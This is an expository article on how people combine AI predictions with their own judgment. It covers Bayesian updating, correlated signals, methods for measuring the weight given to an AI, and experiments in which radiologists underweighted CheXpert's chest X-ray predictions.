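# Do People Give AI Predictions the Right Weight? Evidence and What It Means for Who Decides

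## Combining two sources of evidence

People in many professions now see an AI prediction when they make a decision. A doctor may see a computed probability of disease next to an X-ray, and a judge may see a risk score next to a defendant's file. They usually have other evidence too, and the quality of the decision depends on how they combine it with the prediction. For some simple situations, statisticians have worked out exactly what the best combination is, so we can compare what people actually do with it.

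*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. In a case adapted from that paper, a chest X-ray shows an opacity, a cloudy patch that could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is a likely explanation, but the patient's notes mention no persistent cough, which makes cancer more likely. Suppose the radiologist, who has the image and the notes, puts the probability of pneumonia at 40%, while an AI that has processed only the image puts it at 70%. Someone must decide whether to treat the patient for pneumonia.

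The optimal weight on the AI's 70% is the one that minimizes the expected harm from errors, given the information available at the time. It can be the right weight even if this patient does badly. The two possible errors, treating a patient who does not have pneumonia (a false positive) and missing one who does (a false negative), are rarely equally bad. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, the decision-maker should treat when the odds of disease, p/(1−p), exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If a missed pneumonia is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold is odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. Both 40% and 70% are above it, so the disagreement does not affect whether to treat. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which falls between the two estimates, so the disagreement does affect the decision. A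 doctor who treats despite a low AI prediction may therefore be more worried about missing a case, rather than distrustful of the AI.

### Adding up evidence in log-odds

A signal is any piece of evidence about the case, such as the radiologist's own reading or the AI prediction. To use a prediction of 70%, people need to know whether it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases given that prediction turn out positive. Calibration is not hard to achieve. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) points out that anyone with a record of past predictions and true outcomes can relabel the predictions to match the observed frequencies. But calibration alone doesn't make a prediction useful. An AI that gave every patient the average rate of disease would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions wouldn't help a doctor distinguish patients who have the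 disease from those who don't.

The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the condition is present divided by its probability if the condition is absent. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after the signal are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70. The starting odds are 1 to 999. One flag raises them to 70 to 999, a probability of 6.5%. A second flag, if it is separate evidence, raises them to 4,900 to 999, or 83.1%.

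Much of the research on this subject uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In the example, the starting log-odds are −6.91 and each flag adds 4.25, giving −2.66 after one flag and 1.59 after two. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%, and evidence against the condition has a negative value.

The same arithmetic applies to the pneumonia patient. Suppose 20% of patients with this kind of referral have pneumonia, which is odds of 0.25. The AI's 70% is odds of 2.33, so its signal multiplied the odds by 9.3. Multiplying the radiologist's own odds of 0.67 by 9.3 gives 6.2, a probability of 86%. This is higher than both 40% and 70% because each is above the 20% base rate and so is evidence for pneumonia, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone. If the base rate were 50%, the radiologist's 40% would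 be evidence against pneumonia, and the combined probability would be 61%. Splitting the difference between 40% and 70% gives 55% in both cases.

### When the two signals share information

The 86% figure assumes that the two signals are conditionally independent, which is almost certainly false here. Two signals are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the disease is present, knowing one doesn't help us predict the other. They will still tend to agree, but only because both respond to the disease. Bedside observations and a statistical analysis of laboratory records might come close to meeting this condition. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray will not, because a misleading shadow on the image can push both toward the same error.

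The correct rule for dependent signals starts from the person's own log-odds and adds the log-likelihood ratio of the AI's signal *given what the person already knows*. This gives full weight to the new part of the AI's evidence and none to the rest. The resulting probability is the Bayesian benchmark, which someone who knew the true reliability and overlap of all the signals would reach.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much difference overlap makes in a simple model. The human and the AI each hold a collection of equally informative clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. If the two are equally capable, the best multiplier on each one's log-likelihood ratio is 1/(1+λ). Both ratios therefore count in full when there is no overlap and are multiplied by two thirds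 when the overlap is one half. The correction applies to both because the shared clues appear in both.

In the pneumonia case, an overlap of one half lowers the answer from 86% to 68%, and treating the signals as independent would count the shared half twice. If the radiologist had already used every clue available to the AI, and others besides, the right answer would be the original 40%. The two probabilities on the screen are the same in all of these situations, so the radiologist can't tell from them which situation applies.

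This makes the benchmark very demanding. Amin and colleagues note that it requires complete knowledge of how the truth, the human's signal and the AI's signal vary together, including when the two signals tend to disagree and which is then more likely to be correct. They think human beliefs clearly fall far short of this in most real settings. A radiologist in the middle of a shift has to guess at this relationship, which a researcher could estimate with enough past cases.

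### The best weight on two estimates

Many predictions are about a quantity and not a yes-or-no question, and there the best weight has an explicit formula. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each estimate a child's bone age, in months, from an X-ray. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Let sH and sA be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the human's and the AI's errors, and let r be the correlation between those errors. A combined estimate puts weight w on the AI and 1−w on the human, and the variance of its error is

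w²sA² + (1−w)²sH² + 2w(1−w) r sH sA.

The value of w that makes this as small as possible is

w = (sH² − r sH sA) / (sH² + sA² − 2 r sH sA).

Bates and Granger derived this result for pairs of forecasts in 1969. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the large literature that grew out of it. When r is zero, each estimate's weight is proportional to its precision, 1/s². Unlike the multipliers in log-odds, these weights add to one, because each estimate is a complete answer to the question, while a likelihood ratio only contributes to one.

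Here is how it works out if the human's typical error is 10 months and the AI's is 8.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Weight on the AI | Weight on the human | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | −0.40 | 7.8 |

When the two errors are unrelated, the human estimate should still get 39% of the weight despite being less accurate, and the combination beats the AI alone by a good margin. When the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the human estimate adds nothing. The human's typical error is 10 months in every row, so the difference comes from how much of that error the AI shares.

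The figure of 0.8 follows from the kind of model that Amin and colleagues use, in which each estimate is an average of clues from a common pool. If each clue has a typical error of 40 months, a radiologist who averages 16 clues has a typical error of 10 months, and an AI that averages 25 has a typical error of 8. The correlation between their errors is 0 if they share no clues and 0.5 if they share ten. If the AI uses all 16 of the radiologist's clues, the correlation is 0.8, and the radiologist's estimate is a noisier summary of information the AI has already used. In general, as Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain in *Too similar to combine?*, the less accurate estimate gets no weight in the best combination when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, here 8/10.

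The negative weight on the radiologist in the last row is correct, though it looks like a mistake. Suppose the AI estimates 120 months and the radiologist 130. Because their errors are so closely linked and the radiologist's are larger, most likely both estimates are too high and the radiologist's is further off. The best estimate is then 116, below both. In practice, such weights are unreliable because they depend heavily on the correlation. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the weight on the AI from 1.4 to 2.0, and a modest number of cases can't establish the correlation that precisely. Radchenko and colleagues report that forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. Estimating positive weights can cause problems too. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that once the weights have to be estimated, the supposedly optimal combination can do worse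 than a plain average.

Overlap can reduce the benefit of combining two estimates even when it doesn't change their weights. Two equally accurate estimates should each get half the weight whenever the correlation between their errors is below 1. But if both have a typical error of 10, their average has a typical error of 7.1 when the correlation is 0 and 9.5 when it is 0.8, so the higher correlation removes most of the benefit of a second opinion. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly when the sources are positively dependent.

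### Why information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly could not expect to do worse by looking at the AI prediction before deciding. After seeing the prediction, the person can still do whatever they would have done without it. A Bayesian with correct beliefs departs from that choice only when the new probability gives another action a lower expected loss. So for every possible prediction, the expected loss is no higher than if the person had kept the original choice, and the average over all predictions can't be higher either.

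The rare disease example from Amin and colleagues shows how much combining evidence can help. Imagine 100,000 people, 100 of them sick, and a doctor who treats when the probability of disease is above 50%. The doctor's own flag raises a patient's probability to only 6.5%, so a doctor relying on it alone treats nobody and misses all 100 sick people. Relying on the AI's flag alone gives the same result. If the doctor uses both flags, and they are conditionally independent, 49 sick people and about 10 healthy ones have two flags and receive treatment. Total errors fall from 100 to about 61. The AI is therefore very useful to a doctor with separate evidence, even though it is useless for this decision by itself, and a test of the AI's accuracy alone would not reveal that benefit.

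Ten healthy people in this example do receive a treatment they would otherwise have escaped. The guarantee concerns the average and not each patient.

The result is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to people who learn something uncertain instead of a definite fact. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it fails, under plausible decision rules, for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities.

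If people become less accurate on average after seeing an AI prediction, they must be making some mistake with it, because they could have ignored it. Amin and colleagues express this as an identity for common measures such as squared error, in which the gain from AI assistance equals the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for misusing it. A negative gain means that the penalty exceeds the value of the new information. A small positive gain proves much less, since it could come from people using a little new information well or a lot of it badly.

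A similar check compares the person's final decisions with the AI's predictions alone. When a calibrated AI gives 90%, anyone who follows it will be right in 90% of such cases. If a person sees the 90%, adds their own knowledge and is right less often than that, they have made the decisions worse.

Both checks depend on two conditions. First, the prediction must cost no money and take no attention away from the case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky stress that people may look less hard at a case when an AI has already assessed it, and a fall in accuracy could then come from reduced effort rather than from combining the evidence badly. Second, the measure of accuracy must fit the person's aims. A doctor who cares mostly about missed cases might sensibly use the AI to catch a few more of them while accepting many false alarms, and would then score worse on a simple count of correct answers.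 Asking people for probabilities, and scoring those, avoids this second problem.

### Who makes the decision

If people were ideal reasoners, the question of authority would almost answer itself. The person would see everything and decide, except where the AI was so confident that a human look was not worth the time. Since real people may misuse the prediction, there are four serious candidates for the final decision:

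- the person, with the AI prediction as advice;
- the AI, with no human involved in the individual case;
- a fixed rule, which takes the person's assessment and the AI's and combines them by formula;
- a split of cases, in which some go to the AI and the rest to people, who may or may not see the prediction.

The fixed rule comes closest to the calculations above, but Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out a problem that those calculations leave out, which is that people may exaggerate their assessment if they know a formula will dilute it. Splitting the cases between people and the AI avoids this problem but ignores whatever people know about the cases that go to the AI. Two prominent supporters of such a split in radiology, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol, called for a clear separation of roles between AI systems and radiologists in an editorial in a journal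 of the Radiological Society of North America, which announced it in RSNA (2025).

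## How to measure the weight a person gives an AI prediction

To tell whether someone gives an AI prediction too little weight, we need to know how far it moved their judgment and how far it should have. The actual shift is fairly easy to observe. The right shift depends on how good the person's own judgment and the AI's prediction are and how much they overlap, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle that.

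### Weight of advice

The simplest method comes from psychology. A person makes an estimate, sees someone else's estimate, and then makes a final one. Psychologists call this set-up a judge-advisor system, where "judge" means anyone making an estimate. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a radiologist first puts a child's bone age at 120 months, sees an AI estimate of 130 and settles on 123, they have moved 3 of the 10 months toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it.

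A weight of 0.3 on the AI can be too low or too high, depending on how accurate the person and the AI are. In the earlier bone age example, the radiologist's typical error was 10 months and the AI's was 8, so the best weight on the AI was 0.61 if their errors were unrelated. A radiologist who averaged 0.3 over many such cases would be underweighting the AI. But if the radiologist's typical error were 5 months and the AI's were 10, the best weight would be 0.2, and a radiologist who averaged 0.3 would be overweighting the AI.

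The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If a person first estimates 120 months and the AI predicts 121, staying at 120 gives a weight of 0, moving to 121 gives 1, and moving to 123 gives 3. If the AI also predicts 120, the formula divides by zero. Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* found that the weight fell as the advice got further from the first opinion. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) measured distance more finely in six experiments and found a curve, with low weights for both very near and very distant advice. People were much more likely to keep their first estimate when the advice was near it, but that advice still made them more confident. A weight of zero can therefore mean that a person ignored the advice or that they took it as confirmation.

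Weight of advice has a worse problem when the predictions are probabilities. The pneumonia patient's radiologist estimated 40% and the AI predicted 70%, and the right answer was 86% if their evidence was independent. A radiologist who gave that answer would have a weight of advice of 1.5, which looks like a large overreaction to the AI.

### The log-odds regression

A regression that descends from a 1980 paper by the economist David Grether avoids this problem. Agarwal and colleagues adapted it to AI assistance in their radiology experiment. In their model,

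final log-odds = b × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI's signal) + d × (log-odds before seeing the AI).

When b and d both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. The table applies it to the pneumonia patient, for whom the AI's signal has a likelihood ratio of 9.3. This calculation assumes that the signal and the radiologist's 40% estimate are conditionally independent.

| b | d | Final probability | Reading |
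|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 86% | Bayesian benchmark |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67% | Underweights the AI |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 71% | Underweights both equally |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 83% | Underweights both, and their own evidence more |
| 1.5 | 1 | 95% | Overweights the AI |

A person underweights the AI's evidence when b is below 1. This is easy to confuse with what Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, where b is below d and the AI's evidence gets less weight than the person's own. The person with a b of 0.8 and a d of 0.5 underweights the AI but doesn't show automation neglect. Someone with a b of 1.2 and a d of 1.5 shows automation neglect even though they give the AI too much weight.

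A single case can't separate b from d, because many pairs of values lead to the same answer. The regression needs many cases, each with the person's probability without the AI, their probability with it, the AI's prediction and the truth. The truth is needed to work out how strong the AI's evidence is.

That last step is the difficult one. Suppose the radiologist already has half of the AI's clues, so the right answer for the pneumonia patient is 68%, and the radiologist says exactly 68%. With d equal to 1, a researcher who overlooks the overlap will calculate a b of 0.52 and report underweighting, while one who allows for it will calculate a b of 1.

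Agarwal and colleagues account for the overlap between the radiologist's information and the AI's by estimating how likely the disease is given both the radiologist's unassisted reports and the AI's predictions. They use gradient-boosted trees, a machine learning method that adds up many small decision trees. Subtracting the log-odds of the radiologist's own report from the log-odds of this estimate leaves the new evidence from the AI. They then fit the regression again as if radiologists treated the two signals as independent, and test which version describes the answers better. This lets them look for underweighting and correlation neglect at the same time. The method assumes that the radiologist's reports capture everything the two signals share. But two radiologists can both say 40% for different reasons, and only one of them may have seen the shadow that the AI detected. Including the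 radiologists' reports on the patient's other possible conditions reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

We also can't learn from the regression why b is low. A person who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but underestimates the AI's accuracy will have a low b, and so will a person who knows its accuracy but responds too little. *AI adoption by human experts* isolates the effect of the source. Physicians saw a diagnostic signal of fixed accuracy, which the researchers labelled at random as an AI prediction or the result of a common dipstick test. The physicians updated 41% less when the signal was labelled as AI. This shows that the label matters, without requiring an estimate of overlap, but it doesn't establish which of the two responses was closer to correct.

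### Comparing people with the AI they saw

The earlier check, which compares people's decisions with the AI's predictions alone, needs neither a model of belief nor a first report. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky apply it to all the cases with the same calibrated prediction, x. In those cases, always following the AI has an accuracy of x or 1−x, whichever is larger. The comparison must be separate for each level of x, because people may do badly at some levels and well at others.

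The fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky failed this test when the AI was confident. Failing is strong evidence of underweighting if the person is trying to get as many answers right as possible. Passing proves much less, partly because people only have to beat a coin flip when the AI gives 50%. The test also can't detect overweighting by someone who copies the AI every time, since they will match its accuracy exactly no matter how much useful evidence of their own they ignore.

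### A classifier that sees both estimates

Researchers can measure how much useful evidence people waste by training a statistical classifier to predict the truth from both the human report and the AI prediction. If the classifier is more accurate than people who see the AI prediction, those people had information they didn't use well. Agarwal and colleagues built a simple version for radiology, using logistic regression to predict the correct diagnosis from the radiologist's unassisted report and the AI's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used a similar benchmark to attribute at least 7.7% of their fact-checkers' wrong answers to errors in belief updating.

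The figure is a lower bound because the classifier uses only the number a person reports. A fact-checker who says 60% might have found one good source for the statement and a vague reason to doubt it. An ideal reasoner with all that information would do at least as well as a classifier given only the 60%.

The benchmark measures the size of the loss but doesn't separate its causes. If a person's 90% answers come true only 70% of the time, the classifier will learn to treat 90% as 70%. Some of its advantage then comes from correcting overconfidence the person had before seeing the AI's prediction. The classifier has also learned from the true outcomes of many cases, which most people never get to do. And a flexible classifier can fit chance patterns in its training data, so researchers should score it on cases outside that data.

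### Collecting the data

The regression requires each person's judgment of the same case with and without the AI, but collecting one judgment can affect the other. If people read the case twice in a row, the second look may change their answer even without an AI. They may also anchor on their first answer, which would look like underweighting the AI's prediction. If there is a long gap between readings, they may remember the AI's prediction from the first one.

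Agarwal and colleagues used both designs. In one, 33 radiologists read 60 patient cases four times, with at least two weeks between readings. Their answers moved toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so they don't seem to have remembered it. In the other, 35 radiologists read 50 patient cases without the AI and then again with it.

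A gap between the two readings adds noise, because a radiologist might say 40% one month and 50% the next about the same image, even without AI. The first report is therefore an imperfect record of what the radiologist thought during the second reading, which pulls the estimate of d toward zero and can distort b. Agarwal and colleagues correct for this with other radiologists' reports on the same case. Those reports reflect what is visible in the case but not this radiologist's momentary errors, so the part of the first report that they predict is mostly free of that noise. The correction changed the size of the estimates but not the qualitative findings.

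People also need a reason to report what they believe. The radiology experiment and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), which studied judgments of age from photographs, both gave participants a chance of winning a fixed bonus that fell as the squared error of their answer rose. Someone who believes 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 50% and 0.30 if they report 100%, so they have the best chance of the bonus if they report their true belief. Previous research suggests that explaining the formula in detail makes people less truthful. Both teams therefore told participants only that honest answers gave them the best chance of the bonus, and made the details optional. Agarwal and colleagues offered the $120 bonus to a random subset of radiologists and found no significant difference in their results.

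Finally, measuring the right weight requires a standard for the correct diagnosis. Many chest conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for instance, shows up only on imaging, in surgery or at autopsy. Where tests exist, doctors order them mainly for patients they already suspect have the condition, so the tested patients aren't representative. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to give probabilities for every patient, averaged them, and counted the condition as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in their study therefore means agreement with this panel. Their results held under several other definitions, including a 30% threshold. However, a panel can make the same mistakes as the radiologists it is judging, which would make them look more accurate than they are and make the "correct" weight on the AI too low.

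### One weight or several?

Kovach and colleagues used photographs of people whose ages were known, so they could check participants' answers against the truth. They showed 160 faces to each of 377 US residents, who gave a probability that the person was over 21. An AI then said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21," and participants could revise their answer. The study collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the recommendation. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants' beliefs were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before the recommendation and 66.2% after it, so they would have done about ten percentage points better by always following the AI.

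This looks like ordinary underweighting, and the log-odds regression is consistent with that, with a b of 0.51 and a d of 0.78. But responses varied strangely around the average. In 78.6% of cases, people didn't change their answer. When they were already at least 90% sure that the person was over 21 and the AI agreed, the average change was less than one percentage point. When they put the probability at 10% or less and the AI said "over," their average belief rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. People who started between 40% and 50% moved by only about 8 points when the AI said "over."

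Bayes' rule with independent signals predicts nearly the opposite. The "over" recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 2.75, which should move someone from 2.5% to 6.6%, or from 45% to 69%. If we treat the group averages as one person with a d of 1, we get a b of about 2.9 for the jump from 2.5%, about 0.3 for the small move from 45%, and roughly zero when the AI agrees with a confident person, who doesn't move.

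Kovach and colleagues compared the log-odds model with two rules that don't use likelihood ratios. In the contraction rule, each recommendation has a typical belief, such as 85% after "over," and people move a fixed share of the way toward it. In weighted inertial updating, people keep their belief if they already agree with the AI, and otherwise move part of the way to 50%, the nearest belief consistent with its recommendation. The predictions below follow from the published estimates, using 45% for people who started between 40% and 50%.

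| Starting belief and recommendation | Observed | Log-odds model | Contraction rule | Inertial updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, "over" | 32% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 97.6%, "under" | 78% | 91% | 78% | 71% |
| 45%, "over" | 53% | 62% | 57% | 48% |

Both alternatives fit held-back data better than the log-odds model did, capturing about 91% of the predictable variation in people's answers, against 42%. But when the three models were compared for each participant separately, the log-odds model was the best for 38% of participants, more than either alternative.

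The large moves away from extreme beliefs may be more sensible than they look. The typical participant's first answers had a mean squared error of 0.267, which is worse than saying 50% for every face. Many of the near-certain answers must have been badly overconfident. When the AI contradicted them, people may have reconsidered a guess they had made in about four seconds. In that case, the regression's estimate of how much people respond to the AI includes some correction of their own first answers.

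Whatever the reason, a single b for these people depends on the mix of cases. A study in which the AI often contradicts confident people will tend to find a higher weight than one in which it mostly agrees with them, even with the same people. The estimate also depends on the model. From the same answers, Kovach and colleagues estimate a weight on the AI, relative to the person's own belief, of 0.65 in the log-odds model, 0.56 under inertial updating and between 0.23 and 0.30 under the contraction rule, although these numbers aren't directly comparable. Studies would be more informative if they reported how far people move for each combination of first belief and AI prediction, and used b as a rough summary.

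The pattern may be partly due to the kind of advice. "More likely Over 21" gives no probability, so a person who is already 80% sure of that could reasonably feel they had learned nothing new. But giving half of the participants the AI's accuracy rates made little difference to how they updated. Kovach and colleagues also reanalyzed data from the radiology experiment, where the AI gave probabilities, and found suggestive signs that radiologists also updated most when a fairly confident AI prediction contradicted an extreme belief.

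## Radiologists reading X-rays with AI predictions

Agarwal and colleagues applied most of these methods to radiologists doing something close to their normal work. Their first report, in June 2023, covered 180 radiologists, and the AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them. The August 2026 revision covers 227, and the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The main result in both versions is that radiologists moved their answers toward the AI's predictions but on average did not become more accurate.

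### How the experiment worked

The researchers used 324 patient records from Stanford University's healthcare system, each with a chest X-ray and a clinical history. For each patient, radiologists used a slider to give the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad conditions: airspace opacity (the cloudy patches in the earlier example) and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it. Five specialists judged every case, and by their standard these conditions were present about 15% of the time.

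The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 neural network from Stanford. Its developers trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, none of them in the experiment. It based its predictions only on the X-ray image. Before starting, radiologists saw figures on its accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer questions about the task correctly. Afterwards, only 16% of them said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

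The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the clinical history, both or neither. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's note, which could be a list of symptoms or just the word "Trauma." Varying the predictions and the history separately shows how much each helps and whether having one changes the value of the other.

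Radiologists differ a lot in skill, and their time is expensive. A study that gave the AI to some of them and not to others would have needed a very large number of participants, so the researchers had each person work both with and without it. They used three designs because each has a weakness that the others don't share:

- In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. Memory therefore can't affect the results, but we can't see how anyone's answer changed on a particular case.
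- The second is the design described earlier in which 33 radiologists read every case four times, once in each condition. It shows how answers changed but relies on people forgetting the AI's predictions.
- The third is the one in which 35 radiologists read each case without the AI and then with it. It doesn't rely on forgetting, but some of the change could come from the second look.

The effect of the AI on accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs.

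### What happened to accuracy

The comparison between the AI and the radiologists uses AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition received a higher predicted probability of having it than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85. A simple formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided report reached 0.88, so the radiologists had some useful information that the AI lacked.

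AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked. Agarwal and colleagues measured the AI's effect on radiologists by the distance between the probability a radiologist reported and the panel's verdict, counted as 0% or 100%. With only the X-ray, the average distance was 22.6 percentage points. Clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, or 4.0%. Seeing the AI's predictions raised it by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4, so the data are hard to reconcile with an average improvement of much more than half a point. Radiologists did respond to the predictions, because the gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. They also took about 4% longer.

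A different measure gives a slightly more favorable result. Martin (2026) reanalyzed the public data for 15 conditions in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, a study of which radiologists gain from AI. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the panel's. Radiologists were 90.1% accurate without the AI and 90.6% accurate with it. Most of these conditions are rare, so always answering "absent" would have been more accurate than the radiologists were, with or without the AI.

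The average effect was about zero, but the AI's predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the AI put the probability of a condition below 20%, radiologists who saw the prediction came closer to the panel's verdict. When the prediction was uncertain, in the middle of the range, they moved further from the verdict and made more wrong recommendations about follow-up. Too few predictions were above 80% to say much about their effect.

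An ideal reasoner can't expect to lose by seeing an uncertain prediction, but average distance from the truth is an unreliable way to judge whether radiologists misused one. Suppose a radiologist thinks the probability is 10%, the AI's prediction brings them to 30%, and 30% of such patients really have the condition. Their answer is now exactly right, yet its average distance from the truth has risen from 34 points to 42. (The mean squared error would have fallen, from 0.25 to 0.21.) Counting wrong recommendations can also mislead. The typical radiologist in the study acted as if a false alarm was half as bad as a missed case, so they might reasonably accept more errors in total in order to miss fewer cases. Radiologists recommended follow-up about twice as often as the panel found the conditions, and their recommendations matched its verdicts 73% of the time, compared with about 85% if they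 had never recommended follow-up.

The direction in which radiologists changed their probabilities is better evidence of a mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, but under the Bayesian benchmark, which the researchers estimated from the actual verdicts, they should have lowered them.

One possible reason is that the displayed percentages were too high. In the first design, the AI's predictions averaged about 31%, roughly double the share of cases that the panel considered positive. By the panel's standard, a displayed 40% therefore probably meant less than a 40% chance of disease. A radiologist who took it at face value would have raised their estimate when they should have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether radiologists reason badly about the AI's evidence or misunderstand what its predictions mean.

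They also grouped cases by the radiologist's own unaided answer. The AI seemed to help when radiologists had been unsure and to harm when they had been confident that a condition was absent. Reversion to the mean makes this comparison less trustworthy. A radiologist who happens to give an unusually good answer the first time will probably give a worse one the next time, with or without an AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using data from 140 of the same radiologists. Less skilled radiologists appeared to benefit much more from the AI when the researchers measured unaided skill and benefit on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Grouping cases by the AI's prediction avoids the problem because the prediction is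 the same in both readings.

### Estimating the weights

To find out how radiologists used the predictions, the researchers estimated the weights b and d from the log-odds regression. They used the second and third designs, which gave 11,420 pairs of answers with and without the AI.

They first converted each answer to log-odds, treating anything below 5% as 5% and anything above 95% as 95% to avoid infinite values. Next they calculated how much evidence each AI prediction contained, in three different ways that correspond to three theories of how radiologists think:

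- Radiologists ignore the overlap. They treat the AI's prediction as separate from what they already know, so its evidence is the log-odds of the condition given the prediction, minus the log-odds of the base rate.
- Radiologists allow for the overlap, but consider one condition at a time. The evidence is then whatever the prediction adds to their own report on that condition.
- Radiologists allow for the overlap and use information about all the patient's possible conditions. With b and d equal to 1, this is the Bayesian benchmark.

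For each theory, they then found the b and d that best explained the answers people gave after seeing the AI. If a theory is right, the remaining errors should be unrelated to the AI's prediction and to what other radiologists said about the same case. The J-statistic in the last column below measures how badly each theory fails this test.

| Theory | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on oneself (d) | Misfit |
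|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allows for overlap, one condition | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allows for overlap, all conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The first theory fits far better than the other two, which formal tests reject. These radiologists are best described as giving the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and not noticing that they already had some of that evidence.

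We can apply these weights to the pneumonia patient, whose chance of pneumonia was 40% according to the radiologist and 70% according to the AI. The AI's signal had a likelihood ratio of 9.3, but with a b of 0.26 it multiplies the radiologist's odds by only 1.8. The radiologist ends up at 56%. If the two signals are independent, the right answer is 86%, and if half of the AI's clues are new to the radiologist, it is 68%, so 56% is too low in both cases. If the radiologist already had all the AI's clues, the right answer is the original 40%, and 56% is too high. The two mistakes partly cancel out, and which one is larger depends on the case.

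The estimates for the first theory are much more stable than the 0.53 in the third row. In an earlier revision, from November 2025, Agarwal and colleagues used a different machine learning method (random forests instead of gradient-boosted trees) and estimated almost the same values for the first theory, a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.87. The 0.53 was 0.49 in that revision, and it falls to about zero when the researchers fit the model with another statistical technique, empirical likelihood, which leaves the first row unchanged.

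Correcting the radiologists' own reports makes a bigger difference. Their probabilities averaged 23%, well above the 15% of cases that the panel counted as positive. When Agarwal and colleagues calibrated the unaided reports before fitting the theories, the theory that radiologists ignore overlap still fit best, but b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. By this estimate, radiologists still underweight the AI, though by much less, and automation neglect nearly disappears because b is almost as large as d. All three theories also fit much worse in this version, so it isn't obvious which estimates to prefer. I trust the finding that radiologists underweighted the AI more than any particular value of b.

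### Why underweighting alone can't explain the harm

The theories matter because they make different predictions about when an AI can do damage. Suppose 15% of patients have some condition. A radiologist sees something suspicious on a patient's X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, while a calibrated AI gives 30%. On its own, 30% is evidence *for* the condition, because it is twice the base rate. But if this patient had the condition, an AI given the same image would probably have predicted more than 30%, so for this radiologist the prediction may be evidence *against* it. Suppose 45% of patients with these two estimates have the condition.

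A radiologist who has the weights from the first row of the table and ignores the overlap goes up from 60% to 64%, away from the right answer. A radiologist who allows for the overlap but gives the AI's new evidence only 0.53 of its proper weight comes down to 52%, which is closer to the right answer but not far enough.

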